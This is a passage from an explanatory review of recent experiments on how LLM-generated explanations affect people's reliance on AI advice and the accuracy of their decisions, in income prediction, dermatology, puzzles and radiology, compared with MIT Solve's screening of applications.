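Four sets of experiments closely resemble MIT Solve's comparison of recommendations with and without reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked people online to predict strangers' incomes or school results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had laypeople and physicians diagnose skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published that study in August 2026. Cohen, Feng and colleagues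 (2026) gave students visual puzzles and logic questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had radiologists diagnose patients from scans in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

| Experiment | People | AI's accuracy | Accuracy with explanations | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
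| Marusich and colleagues, income or school results | 320 online participants | 67–76% | No meaningful change from a bare prediction | People followed it more often |
| Xu and colleagues, moles | 623 laypeople | 83% | Up 7.7 points, against 4.8 with a bare prediction | Accuracy fell 21.1 points, against 14.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, skin diseases | 153 primary care physicians | About 79% | Up 17.7 points, against 25.8 (difference not significant) | Accuracy barely changed |
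| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 100 students | 60% | No significant gain over a bare prediction | People caught 16.2% of errors, against 37.5% with probabilities (not significant) |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 80 students | 60% | Higher than with expert-written explanations or probabilities | People caught the most errors with AI explanations |
| Spitzer and colleagues, scans | 101 radiologists | 75–80% | 7.2 points higher than with a bare diagnosis | People followed it about equally often |

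### Plain and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were, which the MIT Solve experiment had not done. GPT-4o predicted from a short profile whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

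The researchers had registered the hypotheses that more persuasive text would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanation, a plain paragraph (p = 0.03 against the prediction alone), and the effect tapered off with extreme persuasion. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, so subtler persuasion could still have an effect.

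In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, explanations increased reliance on GPT-4o's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following right and wrong predictions alike 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points, probably too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The unchanged accuracy is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

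Participants in this experiment had a better chance of catching errors than those in the MIT Solve experiment. They had no two-and-a-half-minute limit, they got feedback, and the profile was short enough to read in full. They still followed wrong predictions more often when the predictions came with reasons.

The presence of text may matter more than its content. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and found that explanations of an energy forecast raised their confidence but not their accuracy. They traced the extra confidence to the presence of text. Because the readers were language models, the result is only weak evidence about how people would respond.

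Some explanations don't change how much people rely on AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 59% of the time without explanations about fairness and 57% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether expertise protects people

In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, laypeople judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and one group also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

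When the AI was right, its advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points with the explanation and 8.6 without, so the explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice. It also added 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice. Overall, accuracy was slightly higher with the explanation because the AI was right five times out of six. This difference was not statistically significant, but the extra harm from wrong advice was (p = 0.035). If the same effects held for a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good if that AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

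Laypeople had difficulty telling good explanations from bad ones. In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by citing standard warning signs such as asymmetry. These signs are real medical criteria, so the explanation looked plausible to someone who could not judge whether they were present in the photograph.

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. Orson Xu, the lead author, explains in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

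The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of error-catching than this suggests. Physicians had to name a disease from a photograph, a much harder task than the laypeople had, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, most of them would probably have been wrong anyway. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy, so this measure would miss much of their over-reliance.

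Physicians also often didn't follow good advice. With AI help, their first answer was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they must have put another disease first in more than half of the cases where the AI was correct. They did often list the right disease among their top three. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

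A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better evidence for an effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, after adjustment for other differences (p = 0.037). But someone who could not diagnose any of the two or three cases the AI got wrong would count as deferential even if they had not followed the AI.

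At MIT Solve, expertise protected screeners only partly, if at all, and the subject matter may explain part of the contrast with physicians. A physician can check a claimed symptom against the photograph and known diseases, but a screener has no similar standard for judging whether an application deserves a reviewer's time.

### When checking is cheap

The argument for explanations is that they can make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attributed over-reliance partly to how people weigh the mental effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), changing that effort and those benefits could reduce the errors that over-reliance causes.

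A screener can check an explanation in seconds if it quotes the applicant's admission of having no prototype, but has to go back and read the whole application if the explanation calls it too weak to send to a reviewer. On this view, people who accept the second kind of explanation are saving effort, and adding more text won't help unless it makes the explanation quicker to check.

The puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues fit this idea. In the visual task, students chose the shape that completed a pattern, so they had to translate a verbal explanation into shapes before they could test it. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Both the questions and the explanations were in words, so students could compare each step of the explanation with the text.

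On the visual puzzles, participants caught 16.2% of the AI's errors with explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The overall test across the four kinds of support fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), but that test was for differences among all four and did not compare this pair directly. In an earlier experiment with 27 students, adding an explanation to a prediction raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

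On the logic questions, explanations by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the most corrected errors. The paper reports the same test statistic for both outcomes, so the statistical significance of the error-correction result needs confirmation. The two tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations, so ease of checking may not explain the difference in results. Unlike MIT Solve's screeners, the students in Cohen and colleagues' study earned money for every correct answer, which gave them a reason to check the AI's answers.

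The best evidence that explanations can improve professional decisions comes from a study of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no reasoning, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step argument of about 190 words. Accuracy in the step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points higher than in the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than in the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning (p = 0.040).

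Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time without it. The benefit of the explanations probably came mainly from cases where the model was right.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The benefit of the explanations remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left less data to detect an effect. None of these recent experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers while keeping the task and the AI the same.

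### Evidence on the proposed remedies

Xu and colleagues tested whether judging before seeing the AI's advice affects accuracy. Half of the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same for both orders, among both laypeople (p = 0.650) and physicians (p = 0.572).

Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment seems to have affected deference more than overall accuracy. When the advice came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points in the group with language-model explanations. Among laypeople, the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend that people judge first, but their results support this more as a way to preserve independent judgment than as a way to improve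 accuracy. MIT Solve's screeners had the AI's advice from the start, which seems to encourage deference.

An early judgment can also make people reject good advice. Cohen and colleagues looked at cases where students' first answer to a visual puzzle conflicted with the AI's. Students switched to the AI's answer in 82% of the cases where they were least confident, compared with 36% of those where they were most confident. Sticking to a first answer helps only if people tend to be more confident when they are right.

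In the nearest test of giving reasons for and against, Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists a list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification. This group was only 2.5 points more accurate than the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, far more often than they followed a wrong diagnosis shown on its own.

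The ranked list may have made the AI look thorough and led people to trust its first choice more. GPT-4 also made errors on different cases in different formats, and some errors may have been harder to spot. The list gave reasons for several answers but did not argue against the leading one, so this experiment did not test presenting both sides of a rejection.

On the visual puzzles, people caught errors at the highest rate when they saw the model's probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant. The probabilities were less useful on the logic questions, where the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction.

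Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words may do less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 208 people in which such explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. However, people were more confident when the AI was more certain. Showing MIT Solve's screeners the scores behind GPT-4's recommendations would let them see which rejections were close, but this would help only if GPT-4 was more likely to be wrong in those cases.

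The closest evidence on inviting people to disagree with an AI concerns warnings. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson found that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's choices about when to rely on a language model. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Asking a screener to find a flaw in a particular argument takes more effort than reading a general warning, and might lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

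### Whether a human check still adds accuracy

These remedies depend on people being able to improve on the AI's judgment. In the mole experiment, laypeople with AI help were right 75.8% of the time, while the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, about 27% of participants did better than the AI they were using.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found that language models had a large advantage over people in a task related to startup evaluation. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models predicted which project in each pair would raise more, and the researchers later compared the resulting rankings with the money raised. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the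 results.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly. Among the 346 managers and three investors with MBA training who also made forecasts, the best ordered about 60% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model alone. An organisation would not have known in advance which model would do best, but several others also outperformed the people by a wide margin.

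The tournament did not test human oversight of the kind used at MIT Solve, because nobody read a model's reasons and decided whether to override it. The forecasters also compared projects in pairs, so unlike MIT Solve's screeners, they never had to decide how strict to be.

The two tasks also differ in what counts as a correct answer. On Kickstarter, backers determine which project raises more money, so a model is right if it predicts their choices. MIT Solve's staff have to judge whether a solution serves the organization's social purpose well enough to be worth a reviewer's time. A model could predict fundraising better than any of them and still apply a standard they would reject.
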